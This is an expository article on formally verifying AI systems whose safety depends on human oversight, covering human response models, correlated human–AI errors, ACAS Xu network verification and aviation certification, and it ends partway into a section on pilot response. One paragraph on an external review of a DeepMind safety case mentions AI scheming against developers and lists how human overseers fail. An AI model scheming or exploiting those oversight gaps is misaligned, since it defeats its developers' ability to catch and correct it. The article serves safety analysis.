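# Formal Verification of AI Systems That Rely on Human Oversight

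## What a proof about an AI system assumes about people

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a specification, a precise written statement of what the system must or must not do. Computer scientists turned to it because, as Edsger Dijkstra pointed out in 1969, testing can reveal bugs but cannot show that none are left. Some safety standards now recommend or require formal verification.

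Many of the AI systems that engineers would like to verify rely on a person. A pilot follows or ignores a collision warning, a driver takes back the wheel, a doctor checks a suggested diagnosis, and an operator in a nuclear plant decides whether an alarm is real. Such systems are safe only if the person notices the machine's errors and acts in time. A proof about the machine can only assume how that person will behave, so its conclusion is only as reliable as that assumption.

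### Models, specifications and proofs

A verification tool works on a model, a mathematical description of the system, and never on the physical system itself. The commonest kind of model lists the states a system can be in and the steps that lead from one state to the next. Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, use two traffic lights as an illustration. Each light is either red or green, so the pair has four states. One obvious specification is that the lights are never green together. In temporal logic, a notation for statements about time, it reads

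$$\Box(\neg g_1 \lor \neg g_2)$$

where $g_1$ means "light 1 is green" and the box means "at every moment". If each light switches on its own, the specification fails, and a tool will produce a counterexample, a concrete sequence of events that breaks it: both lights start red, light 1 turns green, light 2 turns green. Add a rule that a light may turn green only while the other is red, and no reachable state breaks the specification any more. That is a proof, and it covers every possible history of the two lights.

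Searching all the reachable states of a model in this way is called model checking. It runs automatically, but each added component multiplies the number of states, so a large system can have too many for any computer to search. It is still the most popular method for verifying robots. *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots* (Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 181 papers and found that 130 used model checking and 18 used theorem proving. Only 31 of the papers dealt with a machine-learning component.

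In theorem proving, a person constructs the proof and a program called a proof assistant checks every step. A well-known example is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system). Its developers proved properties of the kernel down to the level of its program code. In constraint solving, the engineer instead writes down the logical and arithmetical conditions a violation would have to meet, and a solver such as Z3 searches for values that satisfy them all. If none exist, the violation cannot happen in the model. The seL4 project uses Z3 and other tools to confirm that the machine code matches the program its developers wrote.

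All three methods deliver guarantees about the formal model. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues consider matching that model to the assumptions engineers made at earlier stages to be the largest barrier to certifying a system. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, the kernel's proofs rest on the assumptions that about 340 lines of hand-written low-level code (on ARM processors) are correct, that the hardware works as the model predicts, and that some 1,200 lines of start-up code have left the kernel in a consistent state. Faults can still enter at each of these points, but the list is short, and engineers can review or test each item. None of these assumptions concerns what a person watching the kernel will notice or do.

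### The form of the guarantee

The general shape of such a guarantee comes from the software engineer Michael Jackson. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, drew a line between the machine, which engineers build, and the environment, which they have to take as they find it. For an aircraft's electronics the environment includes the pilot, along with the airframe and the runway. Jackson's formula is

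$$E, S \vdash R$$

Here $E$ describes the environment, $S$ is the specification of the machine, and $R$ is the requirement, meaning what people want to be true in the world. The formula means that $R$ follows logically from $E$ and $S$ alone. Students now learn a version of it as the Zave–Jackson formula, named after Jackson and his collaborator Pamela Zave.

*A reference model for requirements engineering* (Godfrey, Berry and Trefler, 2023), a set of university lectures, also uses traffic lights as an example. Suppose that $S$ holds and the lights are never green together. To conclude that crossing cars never collide, one must also assume that drivers obey the lights and that their cars work. The lecturers suggest that an engineer could avoid relying on drivers' obedience by installing steel walls that pop up on red. Even the walls would need working hardware and a power supply.

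Where an AI system relies on a person, it helps to take the person out of $E$ and write the assumption separately:

$$E, H, S \vdash R$$

If the surroundings behave as assumed ($E$), the person responds as assumed ($H$) and the controller meets its specification ($S$), then the hazard does not occur ($R$). $H$ is the response model, such as "whenever the alarm sounds, the operator presses stop within ten seconds". $R$ is usually a closed-loop property, meaning that it concerns the controller, the machine under control and the surroundings acting together over time, whereas $S$ concerns only the controller. Engineers can also use contracts, in which each component guarantees some behaviour provided that the others, including people, meet stated assumptions.

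When $H$ is false, the machine still satisfies $S$ and the theorem is still true, but the theorem no longer establishes whether $R$ holds. The accident may happen, or luck or some other barrier may prevent it. Godfrey and colleagues retell a runway accident of this type, in which the false assumption was about wheels. The software allowed reverse thrust only when sensors detected that the wheels were turning, on the assumption that an aircraft moving along a runway has turning wheels. On a wet runway, the aircraft slid on a film of water and its wheels did not turn, so the software blocked the reverse thrust that the pilot requested. The aircraft overran the runway, although the software met its specification throughout.

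People are harder to model than machines, as Wang and Pinto (2023) explain in *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems*. Engineers can model a machine because they designed it, and their knowledge of the field helps them model much of its surroundings. A model of the operator has to account for workload, trust, boredom and vigilance, which nobody can measure directly. Wang and Pinto add that safety analysis has traditionally treated the operator only as a mitigation, something that reduces the danger from other failures, and has left out the operator's own ways of failing. Jackson noticed that installing a machine also changes its environment, and that changes in human habits and skills are among the hardest to predict. The operator model $H$ therefore has to describe the operator after a year of working with the machine, who may behave differently from the operator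 in the trials.

### Forms of human oversight

What $H$ must contain depends on how a person oversees the system. If a person must approve each action, no action happens while they are away, but they may approve actions without checking them. If the system acts by itself while a person supervises and can intervene, an absent or distracted supervisor lets everything through, so $H$ must include the assumption that the supervisor will notice trouble within a given time. If a person acts only when the system raises an alarm or hands over a case it cannot settle, nobody needs to watch continuously, but the system won't refer errors it fails to recognise. Designers can reduce the assumptions needed in $H$ by adding a runtime monitor, a simple, separately checked component that watches the AI system and stops or overrides it.

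### The arithmetic of caught errors

Suppose that an AI aid is wrong in 1 case in 100 and that its user checks every answer. If the user catches 90% of the errors, 1 case in 1,000 goes wrong. If the user catches 50%, 1 in 200 does. Over 100,000 cases, that is 100 failures with the first user and 500 with the second, although everything proved about the aid is the same for both. To bring the less careful user back to 1 in 1,000, engineers would have to cut the aid's error rate to 1 in 500, and this would work only if the user did not relax any further.

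The 90% in this sum is easy to misread. It is the share of errors the user catches among the cases that the aid gets wrong, which may be well below the user's accuracy in general. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, made the point with software that marks suspicious areas on breast X-rays for a specialist, the reader. They write the chance of a missed cancer as

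$$P(H_f) = P(H_f \mid M_s)\,P(M_s) + P(H_f \mid M_f)\,P(M_f)$$

where $H_f$ means that the reader fails, $M_f$ that the machine fails and $M_s$ that it succeeds. The example of the 1-in-100 aid keeps only the last term, since it supposes that users never spoil a correct answer. Readers of X-rays do sometimes dismiss a cancer that the software has marked, and no improvement to the software can push the total below that rate.

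Strigini and colleagues then use invented but realistic figures. Nine cases in ten are easy, and on those the reader misses 14% of cancers when the software has marked them and 18% when it has not. On the difficult tenth, the figures are 40% and 90%. Overall, the reader and software together miss 18.9% of cancers. Cutting the software's failures tenfold on the easy cases lowers this to 18.7%. The same cut on the difficult cases lowers it to 17.1%, because that is where the reader depends on the software.

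### Why people and machines fail together

Multiplying the person's general error rate by the machine's, instead of using the conditional figure, is valid only if the two err independently. Strigini and colleagues show that even when person and machine examine a case separately, the chance that both miss something equals the product of their error rates plus a covariance term. This term is positive when the cases that are hard for one tend to be hard for the other.

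*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) gives a worked example for a hospital. In 1,000 hypothetical cases, the clinician is wrong in 9.5% and the model in 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71% of cases. If both are instead wrong in 1.5%, the clinician is right in only 80% of the cases the model gets wrong, compared with about 90% overall, and about twice as many errors get past both as independence would predict.

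Software engineers learned long before hospitals had AI that separately written versions of a program can fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are harder for everybody. They had hoped the versions would fail independently, so that one could cover for another. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions through a million tests each, and the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

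People and current AI models also tend to get the same questions wrong. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgements on 3,957 questions of the kind that arise in overseeing AI, such as whether an AI agent's plan is unsafe. Unaided panels of three people were right on 62.5% of all questions but on only 36.7% of those that the Sonnet model got wrong. Errors by people and models correlated at 0.41, where 0 means no association and 1 means complete overlap. Errors by two AI models, Sonnet and Gemini, correlated at 0.60, so on these tasks a person was still a more independent check than a second model.

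The overlap was worse when raters had help from the AI. When Sonnet offered each rater up to three candidate answers with reasons, the panels' overall accuracy barely changed, at 61.7%, but their accuracy on the questions Sonnet got wrong by itself fell to 20.6%. The comparison is observational, so it cannot establish that the help caused the drop, which would not have been visible from overall accuracy alone.

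One likely contributor is automation bias, the tendency to follow automatic advice without enough checking or to miss what the automation did not flag, which trials with clinicians have measured. The clinician's answer can also influence the model's. Amoei and colleagues cite an analysis of 58 cases in which a model's answer included every diagnosis on the clinician's list 48% of the time when it answered second, and 3% of the time when it answered first. They propose that clinicians record a judgement before they see the model's. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI in software development, treats the independence of a given person from a given machine as something to measure, and warns that a badly organised review easily destroys it.

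Trust calibration means relying on a system about as much as its reliability in the situation warrants, which avoids both automation bias and its opposite, needless distrust. The idea developed around operators of industrial automation. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object that it fits only well-defined problems, because judging that someone trusted a system too much requires knowing which of its outputs were correct. The objection is weaker for systems with a formal specification, since someone has already had to write down what counts as a hazard. It regains some force in emergencies that the specification's writers did not foresee.

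### Bainbridge's ironies

The classic statement of the worry about $H$ is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper on process plants with examples from the flight deck. Bainbridge observed that designers who regard the operator as unreliable automate what they can and leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. The operator's job is then mostly to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

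Physical skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring an automated process may now perform like an inexperienced one. Yet a takeover usually comes when something is wrong with the process, which calls for more skill than usual. The operator may also not know the plant's current state. Bainbridge noted that manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who must take over from automation in a hurry doesn't have time for that. Bainbridge also suspected that the automated plants of the time were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have.

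People are also poor at monitoring automated systems. Vigilance experiments had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Keeping a log does not help much, because operators can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it is beyond control. And if designers installed a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has no good basis for judging which of its decisions to accept, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task".

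Bainbridge still saw a need for automation, because failures that develop within seconds require a reliable automatic response. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she argued, they should not build the plant. For slower failures, regular practice on a simulator can give operators more time to deal with the problem. The paper's last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

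### Certification and safety cases

Someone has to decide whether a given $H$ is good enough. Certification is the formal decision, usually by a public authority or a body it recognises, that a system meets the rules for a stated use. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough for that use. A formal proof can be part of that evidence, typically for $S$. The evidence for $H$ has to come from elsewhere, such as simulator trials, studies of how people use the system and operating records.

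Critics of a safety case tend to target its assumptions about people. Outside reviewers examined a Google DeepMind safety case, which argued that an AI model lacked the abilities needed for scheming, that is, for pursuing hidden aims against its developers' wishes. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) includes the counter-argument that the case relied on human oversight without justifying it or adequately specifying what it would consist of in operation. The reviewers listed automation bias, alert fatigue and time pressure among the predictable ways in which overseers fail, and pointed out that an AI system may produce more output than people can realistically review.

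## Neural networks for aircraft collision avoidance

Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system as a last safeguard against hitting another aircraft. It tracks nearby traffic and, when another aircraft comes too close, gives the pilot an instruction, called an advisory, such as to climb. The current system, TCAS II, often raises false alarms, and standards bodies in the United States and Europe have written specifications for a successor, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X). Researchers proposed running part of ACAS X on neural networks, and those networks became the best-known test case in neural network verification. They illustrate the difference between proving that a network has a stated property and proving that an aircraft obeying the network avoids collisions.

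### From a table of advisories to 45 networks

ACAS X rests on a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of decisions under uncertainty. Its states describe an encounter: where the other aircraft (the intruder) is, how both aircraft are moving, and which advisory the pilot last received. Its actions are the possible advisories. For each state and action the model gives the probabilities of the next state and a reward, which is strongly negative for a near collision and mildly negative for an alert. A computer then works out a value for every advisory in every state:

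$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

Here $r(s,a)$ is the reward for issuing advisory $a$ in state $s$, and $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that state $s'$ comes next. In flight, the system looks up the current state in the table of $Q$ values and issues the advisory with the highest value.

The table is too big to store on an aircraft's computer. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani et al., 2026) reports that the raw output runs to hundreds of gigabytes. The table for ACAS Xu, the drone version, which advises turns, still exceeds 2 gigabytes after engineers thinned it by a factor of about 180. A recent flight management computer has 512 megabytes of memory.

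In 2016 Kyle Julian, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues therefore trained neural networks to reproduce the table at about a thousandth of its size. Bak and Tran (2022) describe the design in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*. The system issues one of five advisories: clear of conflict (do nothing), a weak turn left or right at 1.5 degrees per second, or a strong turn left or right at 3 degrees per second. It chooses the advisory based on seven quantities: the distance to the intruder, its bearing, its relative heading, the speeds of the two aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory.

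The designers trained 45 networks, one for each combination of the last two quantities (nine values for the time and five previous advisories). Each network takes the other five quantities as input, passes them through six layers of 50 neurons and returns five scores, one per advisory. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score. Each network has about 13,000 adjustable numbers, and all 45 together have about 600,000.

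### How a verifier handles a network

The networks are small by present standards, but nobody can work out a network's rules by reading 13,000 numbers. A verifier can instead check whether a network has a specific property. For example, one property that researchers wrote for ACAS Xu requires the system to command a turn if the intruder is straight ahead and approaching. The verifier receives the range of inputs that counts as "straight ahead and approaching" and the negation of the property, which is that "clear of conflict" has the lowest score. It then uses constraint solving to search the range for an input that satisfies the negation. If none exists, the property holds throughout the range.

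The difficulty comes from the neurons. Each one computes a weighted sum $z$ of its inputs and applies the rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$$

The neuron outputs zero when $z$ is negative and outputs $z$ when it is positive. Its behaviour is linear in each case, and computers solve linear problems quickly. But a network with 300 such neurons has $2^{300}$ combinations of cases, roughly a 2 followed by 90 zeros, which is too many for a verifier to check one by one.

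A network with two neurons is enough to show how. Let the inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ each lie between −1 and 1, and let

$$z_1 = x_1 + x_2, \qquad z_2 = x_1 - x_2, \qquad y = \mathrm{ReLU}(z_1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(z_2)$$

The specification is that $y$ never exceeds 2.5.

The method that takes the least computation is the simplest form of bound propagation, which pushes ranges through the network layer by layer. Both $z_1$ and $z_2$ lie between −2 and 2, so each neuron outputs a value between 0 and 2, and $y$ lies between 0 and 4. This result is inconclusive because 4 is more than 2.5. The estimate is loose because it lets each neuron reach its maximum regardless of the other, even though they share the same inputs.

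A better method keeps track of the inputs. Over the range from −2 to 2, the ReLU curve never rises above the straight line from (−2, 0) to (2, 2), so $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) \le z/2 + 1$. Adding the two bounds gives

$$y \le \frac{z_1 + z_2}{2} + 2 = x_1 + 2 \le 3$$

The input $x_2$ cancels out, and the bound drops from 4 to 3, which is still above 2.5. This method is called linear bound propagation, and the most successful verifiers depend on it.

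The verifier now splits on the first neuron. If $z_1 \le 0$, that neuron outputs zero and the other outputs at most 2, so $y \le 2$ and this case is finished. If $z_1 \ge 0$, the first neuron outputs $x_1 + x_2$, but the best linear bound on $y$ is still 3, so the verifier also splits on the second neuron. If $z_2 \ge 0$, then $y = (x_1 + x_2) + (x_1 - x_2) = 2x_1 \le 2$. If $z_2 \le 0$, then $y = x_1 + x_2 \le 2$. In every case $y \le 2$, which proves the specification.

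The two neurons allow four combinations, and the verifier examined three. This saving makes the search possible in a large network, since the verifier can skip every combination beneath a branch that a bound settles early. The method is called branch and bound. If the specification had required that $y$ never exceed 1.5, the branch with both neurons active would have produced a counterexample, such as $x_1 = 0.8$ and $x_2 = 0$, which gives $y = 1.6$.

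The size of the input range matters as much as the size of the network. If $x_1$ lies between 0.5 and 1 and $x_2$ between −0.5 and 0.5, neither sum is ever negative, so the network is simply $y = 2x_1$ and the verifier has nothing to split. A verifier can therefore handle a huge network over a tiny range of inputs but get stuck on a modest one over a wide range.

### What Reluplex proved, and what verifiers can do now

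In 2017 Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues published Reluplex, the first solver of its kind built for neural networks. It extends the simplex method, a standard way to solve systems of linear constraints. Reluplex treats the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables, temporarily allows their values to violate the ReLU function, and repairs the violations one at a time. It considers a neuron's two cases, active and inactive, separately only when repairs keep failing.

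Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex, their verification algorithm, on the 45 neural networks of the ACAS Xu prototype. They checked ten properties, including one about how a network should respond to an intruder straight ahead. Researchers now use these properties as a benchmark of 186 verification problems, with four properties tested on all 45 networks and six on a single network each. Reluplex's original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

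The same 186 problems are still part of the field's annual competition, which now allows under two minutes for each. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that 13 tools took part. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bound propagation on graphics processors with branch and bound. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, about 94%, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for 1,182. Second place, with 3,108 solved, went to a verifier that two researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months using the AI coding tool Claude Code.

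The networks in the competition range from a few hundred adjustable numbers to 138 million. The largest is an image classifier, and the questions about it concern small changes to particular photographs. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes some problems that alter a single pixel and others that alter all 150,528 input values slightly. A proof of this type covers only images close to one photograph. ACAS Xu has only five inputs, and its properties cover large parts of their range.

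Verifiers can run out of time even when they check only inputs close to a single image. Ladner and colleagues describe six image classifiers, trained specifically to be easy to certify, on which the verifier α,β-CROWN failed to finish 2,994 of 60,000 problems within 1,000 seconds each. On the worst of the six, it left 14% of problems undecided.

Verifiers also make mistakes. The organisers counted 94 answers from the fourth-placed tool, and one from the winner, that were wrong or reported a violation without a valid counterexample. Some errors occur because the mathematics assumes exact numbers but computers round them. The organisers now include problems with known answers to catch faulty tools, and they hope eventually to require each tool to output a proof that a separate program can check. Proof assistants already work that way, but until the competition's tools do, a verdict of "safe"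 depends on the verifier being free of bugs.

### Why a property of the network does not settle safety

In the notation $E, H, S \vdash R$, the ten Reluplex properties all belong to $S$, and none of them is $R$, the requirement that the aircraft do not collide. Bak and Tran give two reasons why these properties do not imply $R$. First, each run of the network produces one advisory, and whether it helps depends on how the aircraft moves in response. Second, the system runs again every second and may change its advice, so a sequence of advisories can end in a collision even if each was reasonable when issued.

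Settling $R$ therefore requires a closed-loop analysis. Bak and Tran worked backwards from collisions. Calculating forwards from every possible encounter is difficult because the set of encounters is enormous and estimates of where the aircraft might be grow looser at every step.

### Working backwards from the collision

Bak and Tran examined the early ACAS Xu prototype under assumptions that favoured it. The sensors are perfect, the intruder flies straight at constant speed, and the aircraft carrying the system (the ownship) follows every advisory exactly and immediately. They acknowledge that a real system must cope with noise, pilot delay and a manoeuvring intruder, but argue that it should at least be safe without these complications.

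They define a state as unsafe if the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and have no time left before losing vertical separation.

1. Round the state of the encounter before it reaches the network. In the first attempt, positions fell into cells 500 feet wide, speeds into steps of 100 feet per second and headings into steps of 1.5 degrees. Every state in a cell now gives the network the same input and gets the same advisory, so a single run of the network covers the whole cell. No verifier has to look inside the network at all.
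2. Divide all the unsafe states into cells. This gave 1,267,200 starting points, counting the different previous advisories and whether the aircraft were level with each other or converging vertically.
3. For each one, calculate exactly where the aircraft must have been one second earlier. For a constant rate of turn this is a single matrix multiplication.
4. Run the networks on the cells that cover those earlier positions, and keep only the cells where the network would have issued the advisory that leads to the collision.
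5. Repeat. If no earlier positions remain, that collision cannot happen. If the trail leads back to a distance beyond 60,760 feet, about 10 nautical miles, where the system is not yet active, it is a complete path from a normal flight to a collision.

A path found this way belongs to the rounded system, so Bak and Tran replayed each one on the original networks without rounding. When a replay ended safely, they made the cells smaller and tried again. They prove that this procedure must end with either a proof that the rounded system is safe or a real counterexample in the original system.

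It produced real counterexamples within a minute. In the most troubling one, the ownship flies at 114 feet per second (about 68 knots) and an intruder approaches from behind at 1,100 feet per second (about 650 knots). The ownship is already moving clear of the intruder's track. When the aircraft are about 54,500 feet apart, the network commands a weak right turn, which gradually takes the ownship back across the intruder's path. After following advisories for 54 seconds, the ownship is 254 feet from the intruder. Without the advisories, the two would have missed each other.

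Another case, 159 seconds long, points to a possible cause. A few seconds before the collision, the advisory flips from weak left to strong right just as the intruder's bearing passes directly behind the ownship. The network receives the bearing as an angle between −180 and 180 degrees, so a tiny movement across that point makes the input jump from one end of the range to the other.

Bak and Tran proved the rounded system safe only under narrower conditions, with the ownship flying between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. The proof took 32 minutes of computing and covered 3.7 million cases. At 964 feet per second, they found another collision with the original networks. The proof applies only to the rounded system, so anyone relying on it would have to install the rounding step in the aircraft too.

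These failures are the fault of the prototype's advice, because the pilot in the model complies perfectly and the speeds were within the range for which the designers had trained the networks. However, many of them involve a slow aircraft and an intruder close to the speed of sound, and the method shows only that a collision is possible, not how often it would occur. Bak and Tran also simulated random encounters between aircraft at the same altitude and found about 17 collisions in every 1.5 million encounters.

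The usual test for these systems would have hidden the problem, because it compares the number of near collisions with and without the system over many simulated encounters, and a system that prevents many and causes a few does well. Simulation also misses rarer failures. In 150 million random encounters with vertical convergence, the fastest ownship to collide was flying at 343 feet per second, far below the 964 feet per second that the backward search found.

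### Checking vertical advisories against a proven rule

Bak and Tran replaced the network's exact behaviour with a rounded approximation. Another way to close the loop keeps the network exact and simplifies the physics beforehand. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, rely on a logic designed for programs that interact with moving objects. A typical statement in it has the form

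$$\textit{start} \rightarrow [(\textit{control}\,;\,\textit{motion})^*]\,\textit{safe}$$

The star means any number of repetitions, and the square brackets mean "after every possible run". So if the starting conditions hold, the outcome is safe however many times the controller acts and the vehicles move. The guarantee has no time limit, whereas most closed-loop tools for neural networks cover only a fixed number of seconds.

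The running example is a car that follows another at a distance. An engineer first writes a loose rule for the controller, called a control envelope: it may always brake fully, and it may do anything else only if the gap will remain long enough to brake in. A person then proves in the logic, with software assistance, that any controller obeying this rule prevents a crash forever. The proof also yields an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that the rule preserves at every step. In every state that satisfies the invariant, the network must choose an action the rule permits. Checking this involves only a single run of the network for each state, so a verifier can do it. If the check succeeds, the guarantee also holds for the car controlled by the network.

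The rule contains squares and products, such as the square of a speed in a braking distance, but fast verifiers accept only linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues therefore replace these terms with linear bounds, use an existing verifier to search the simplified problem for counterexamples, and check any apparent counterexample against the exact formula. For one of the aircraft networks, this check showed that every apparent counterexample was a false alarm.

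Teuber and colleagues applied the method to VCAS, an open-source approximation of the vertical part of ACAS X. VCAS has nine networks, one for each possible previous advisory, and each network has six layers of 45 neurons. The control envelope came from earlier work by Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues, who had proved which vertical advisories are safe. Teuber and colleagues considered intruders in level flight, with 6 to 40 seconds left before the encounter, and covered the networks' full input range for altitude difference and the ownship's climb or descent rate.

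Two of the eight networks analysed were safe, those that apply when the previous advisory was "do not climb" or "do not descend". The other six were unsafe. In one example, the pilot has been told to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more. The network then commands a descent at 1,500 feet per minute or more, and a near collision follows six seconds later. For each unsafe network, the tool listed every region of inputs that leads to an unsafe outcome, from about 5,000 regions for one network to about 49,000 for another. These numbers do not measure risk, since a region may be tiny or rarely visited, but engineers could use the list to retrain the network or to decide where another controller should take over.

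The two positive results also have limits. The analysis leaves out the advisory "clear of conflict", so a network that wrongly gives this advisory instead of a warning would still pass. A partial search with climbing or descending intruders also found unsafe advisories from both networks that had passed.

A side experiment in the same work shows why testing had not exposed such problems. Teuber and colleagues trained a network to steer an airship around obstacles in gusty wind, and the airship flew 30,000 time steps without a crash. Verification then found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the input range. These actions led to crashes only after particular sequences of gusts, which random wind almost never produced.

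Exact analysis over a wide range of inputs is slow, even for small networks. The VCAS networks, with 270 neurons, were the largest that Teuber and colleagues had verified, and each unsafe one took 3.5 to 5.5 hours to analyse. Tools that check only small neighbourhoods of an input can sometimes handle networks with hundreds of thousands of neurons.

### Safety Nets

Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center use a Safety Net, which combines a network with a table of every input on which the network errs, so the network itself need not be correct everywhere. The system checks the table first and returns the stored advisory if the current input is there. Otherwise, it runs the network. The idea came from Mathieu Damour and colleagues in 2021, and the German team published the first open implementation in August 2026, for VCAS and its horizontal counterpart, HCAS.

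The original ACAS X table gives values only at the points of a grid, so the team could simply run the trained networks on every point, compare the answers with the table and store the disagreements. They also trained the networks on every point. Machine-learning engineers normally hold some data back to check that a network can handle cases it has not seen, but here there are no unseen cases, and the aim is to memorise the table.

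| | HCAS (turns) | VCAS (climbs and descents) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Agreement with the original table | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the error table | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

The agreement rates imply about 7,500 stored errors for HCAS and about 800,000 for VCAS. Both systems fit into the 512 megabytes of a modern flight computer, and both produce a result in under a tenth of a millisecond on a desktop processor, when only one result per second is required. A better network needs a shorter table, but a long enough table makes even a poor network exact. The vertical agreement rate deserves some caution because, in the team's own comparison of network designs, the vertical networks made far fewer errors than the horizontal ones, the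 opposite of the final figures.

The guarantee of complete agreement applies only at the grid points. Real aircraft are almost never exactly on one, so the system first rounds each measurement to the nearest point. HCAS has 41 values for the intruder's bearing. If they are evenly spaced, they are 9 degrees apart, and an intruder 4 degrees to the left gets the same advisory as one 4 degrees to the right. The original ACAS X instead interpolates between the values at the surrounding points. A Safety Net can therefore issue a different advisory from the system it copies when a measurement falls between grid points, and nothing in the construction limits how often this happens.

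Damour and colleagues had covered the space between the points by dividing the input space into boxes and using verifiers, including Reluplex, to check the network over the whole of each box. They did this only for one value of the time to closest approach and one fixed pair of speeds. The German team covers all the time values and both systems, but only at isolated points. A rounded controller does suit Bak and Tran's backward search well, because the search only needs to run the controller on a finite set of inputs and would work on the network and the error table together.

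The published sizes are also a poor guide to a real installation. HCAS fixes both aircraft at 200 feet per second, whereas the ACAS Xu standard covers speeds up to 600 knots. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a comparable grid for the full standard would have about 1.2 billion points for each part of the system, more than 20,000 times as many as HCAS has. They present their work as a demonstration of the method.

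A more basic limit is that the copy also reproduces the original's errors. Teuber and colleagues note that Jeannin's team had found the original ACAS X proposal unsafe in some situations. A Safety Net for that table would reproduce every unsafe advisory at the grid points.

### What certification asks for

Aviation authorities approve airborne software largely by checking how its developers worked. Under the main standard, DO-178C, developers write requirements, trace each piece of code to a requirement and test it against that requirement. A trained network has no piece of code that corresponds to a requirement such as "turn if the intruder is ahead". Christensen and colleagues report that engineers have fitted machine learning into the existing rules for some less critical functions, such as recognising runway signs, but that more critical functions need new methods.

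The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls its approach to machine learning "learning assurance". Issue 02 of its concept paper, from 2024, covers systems that assist a person or work in a team with one. It extends the usual V-shaped development process, in which each design stage has a matching test stage, into a W with extra steps for training a model and verifying what it has learned. Developers must give a measurable bound on how much worse the model could do on new data than on its training data. They must also verify the trained model against its requirements, then repeat this for the version that runs on the aircraft.

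A Safety Net suits these objectives unusually well. For large networks, statistical bounds on performance with new data are usually too loose to be useful, as EASA's own paper acknowledges. Christensen and colleagues argue that a Safety Net makes the gap between performance on training data and on new data exactly zero, because every valid input has already been checked, and that the same exhaustive check counts as verification against the requirements. Their argument is sound if "valid input" means a grid point and "requirement" means the table. But this is the developers' reading of the guidance, and an authority might still ask about the rounding or the table.

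The rules are still changing. EASA published a formal rule proposal on trustworthy AI in November 2025, intended to align with the EU's AI Act. It has also released a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, which widens the scope from machine learning to AI in general and renumbers the objectives. That draft was still open for consultation when Christensen and colleagues wrote in August 2026. They expect their argument to carry over and to become easier in one respect, because the new text separates the bound developers predict in advance from the one they demonstrate afterwards, and a Safety Net can satisfy the demonstrated bound directly.

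The industry's own standard, AS/ARP6983, was not ready either. A joint working group of SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE has been drafting it to cover the development and certification of aviation products that contain machine learning. Christensen and colleagues still described it as forthcoming in August 2026. But engineers have already written a certification argument for the 2021 Safety Net that links each piece of evidence to the draft's objectives.

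Both sets of objectives cover the network and its development, while other parts of the approval cover the pilot. The studies in this section make different assumptions about what the pilot does. Bak and Tran assume that the aircraft follows each advisory exactly and immediately, while Christensen and colleagues adopt an operating concept in which the pilot must first judge whether it is safe to comply.

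## How pilots respond to automatic warnings

TCAS II gives pilots a few seconds to respond to an advisory, and researchers can use radar recordings to compare that time with what pilots do. The system is conventional software, but the neural networks proposed for its successor would give similar instructions to the same pilots, so its record is good evidence on which to base the response model $H$ in their proofs. The Boeing 737 MAX was certified using a similar assumption about reaction time, which proved wrong in two fatal crashes.

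### The standard pilot

TCAS first issues a traffic alert to prepare the crew, then a resolution advisory that instructs the pilot to climb, descend, level off or limit the aircraft's vertical speed. A climb or descend advisory normally requires a vertical speed of 1,500 feet per minute. Londner and Moss explain in *Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to Collision Avoidance System Resolution Advisories* that the TCAS logic assumes the pilot starts to respond after 5 seconds and accelerates the aircraft vertically at 0.25 g, a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity. TCAS chooses and times its advisories on that basis. If it changes an advisory partway through, the standard model assumes that the pilot responds after only 2.5 seconds and accelerates at 0.35 g.

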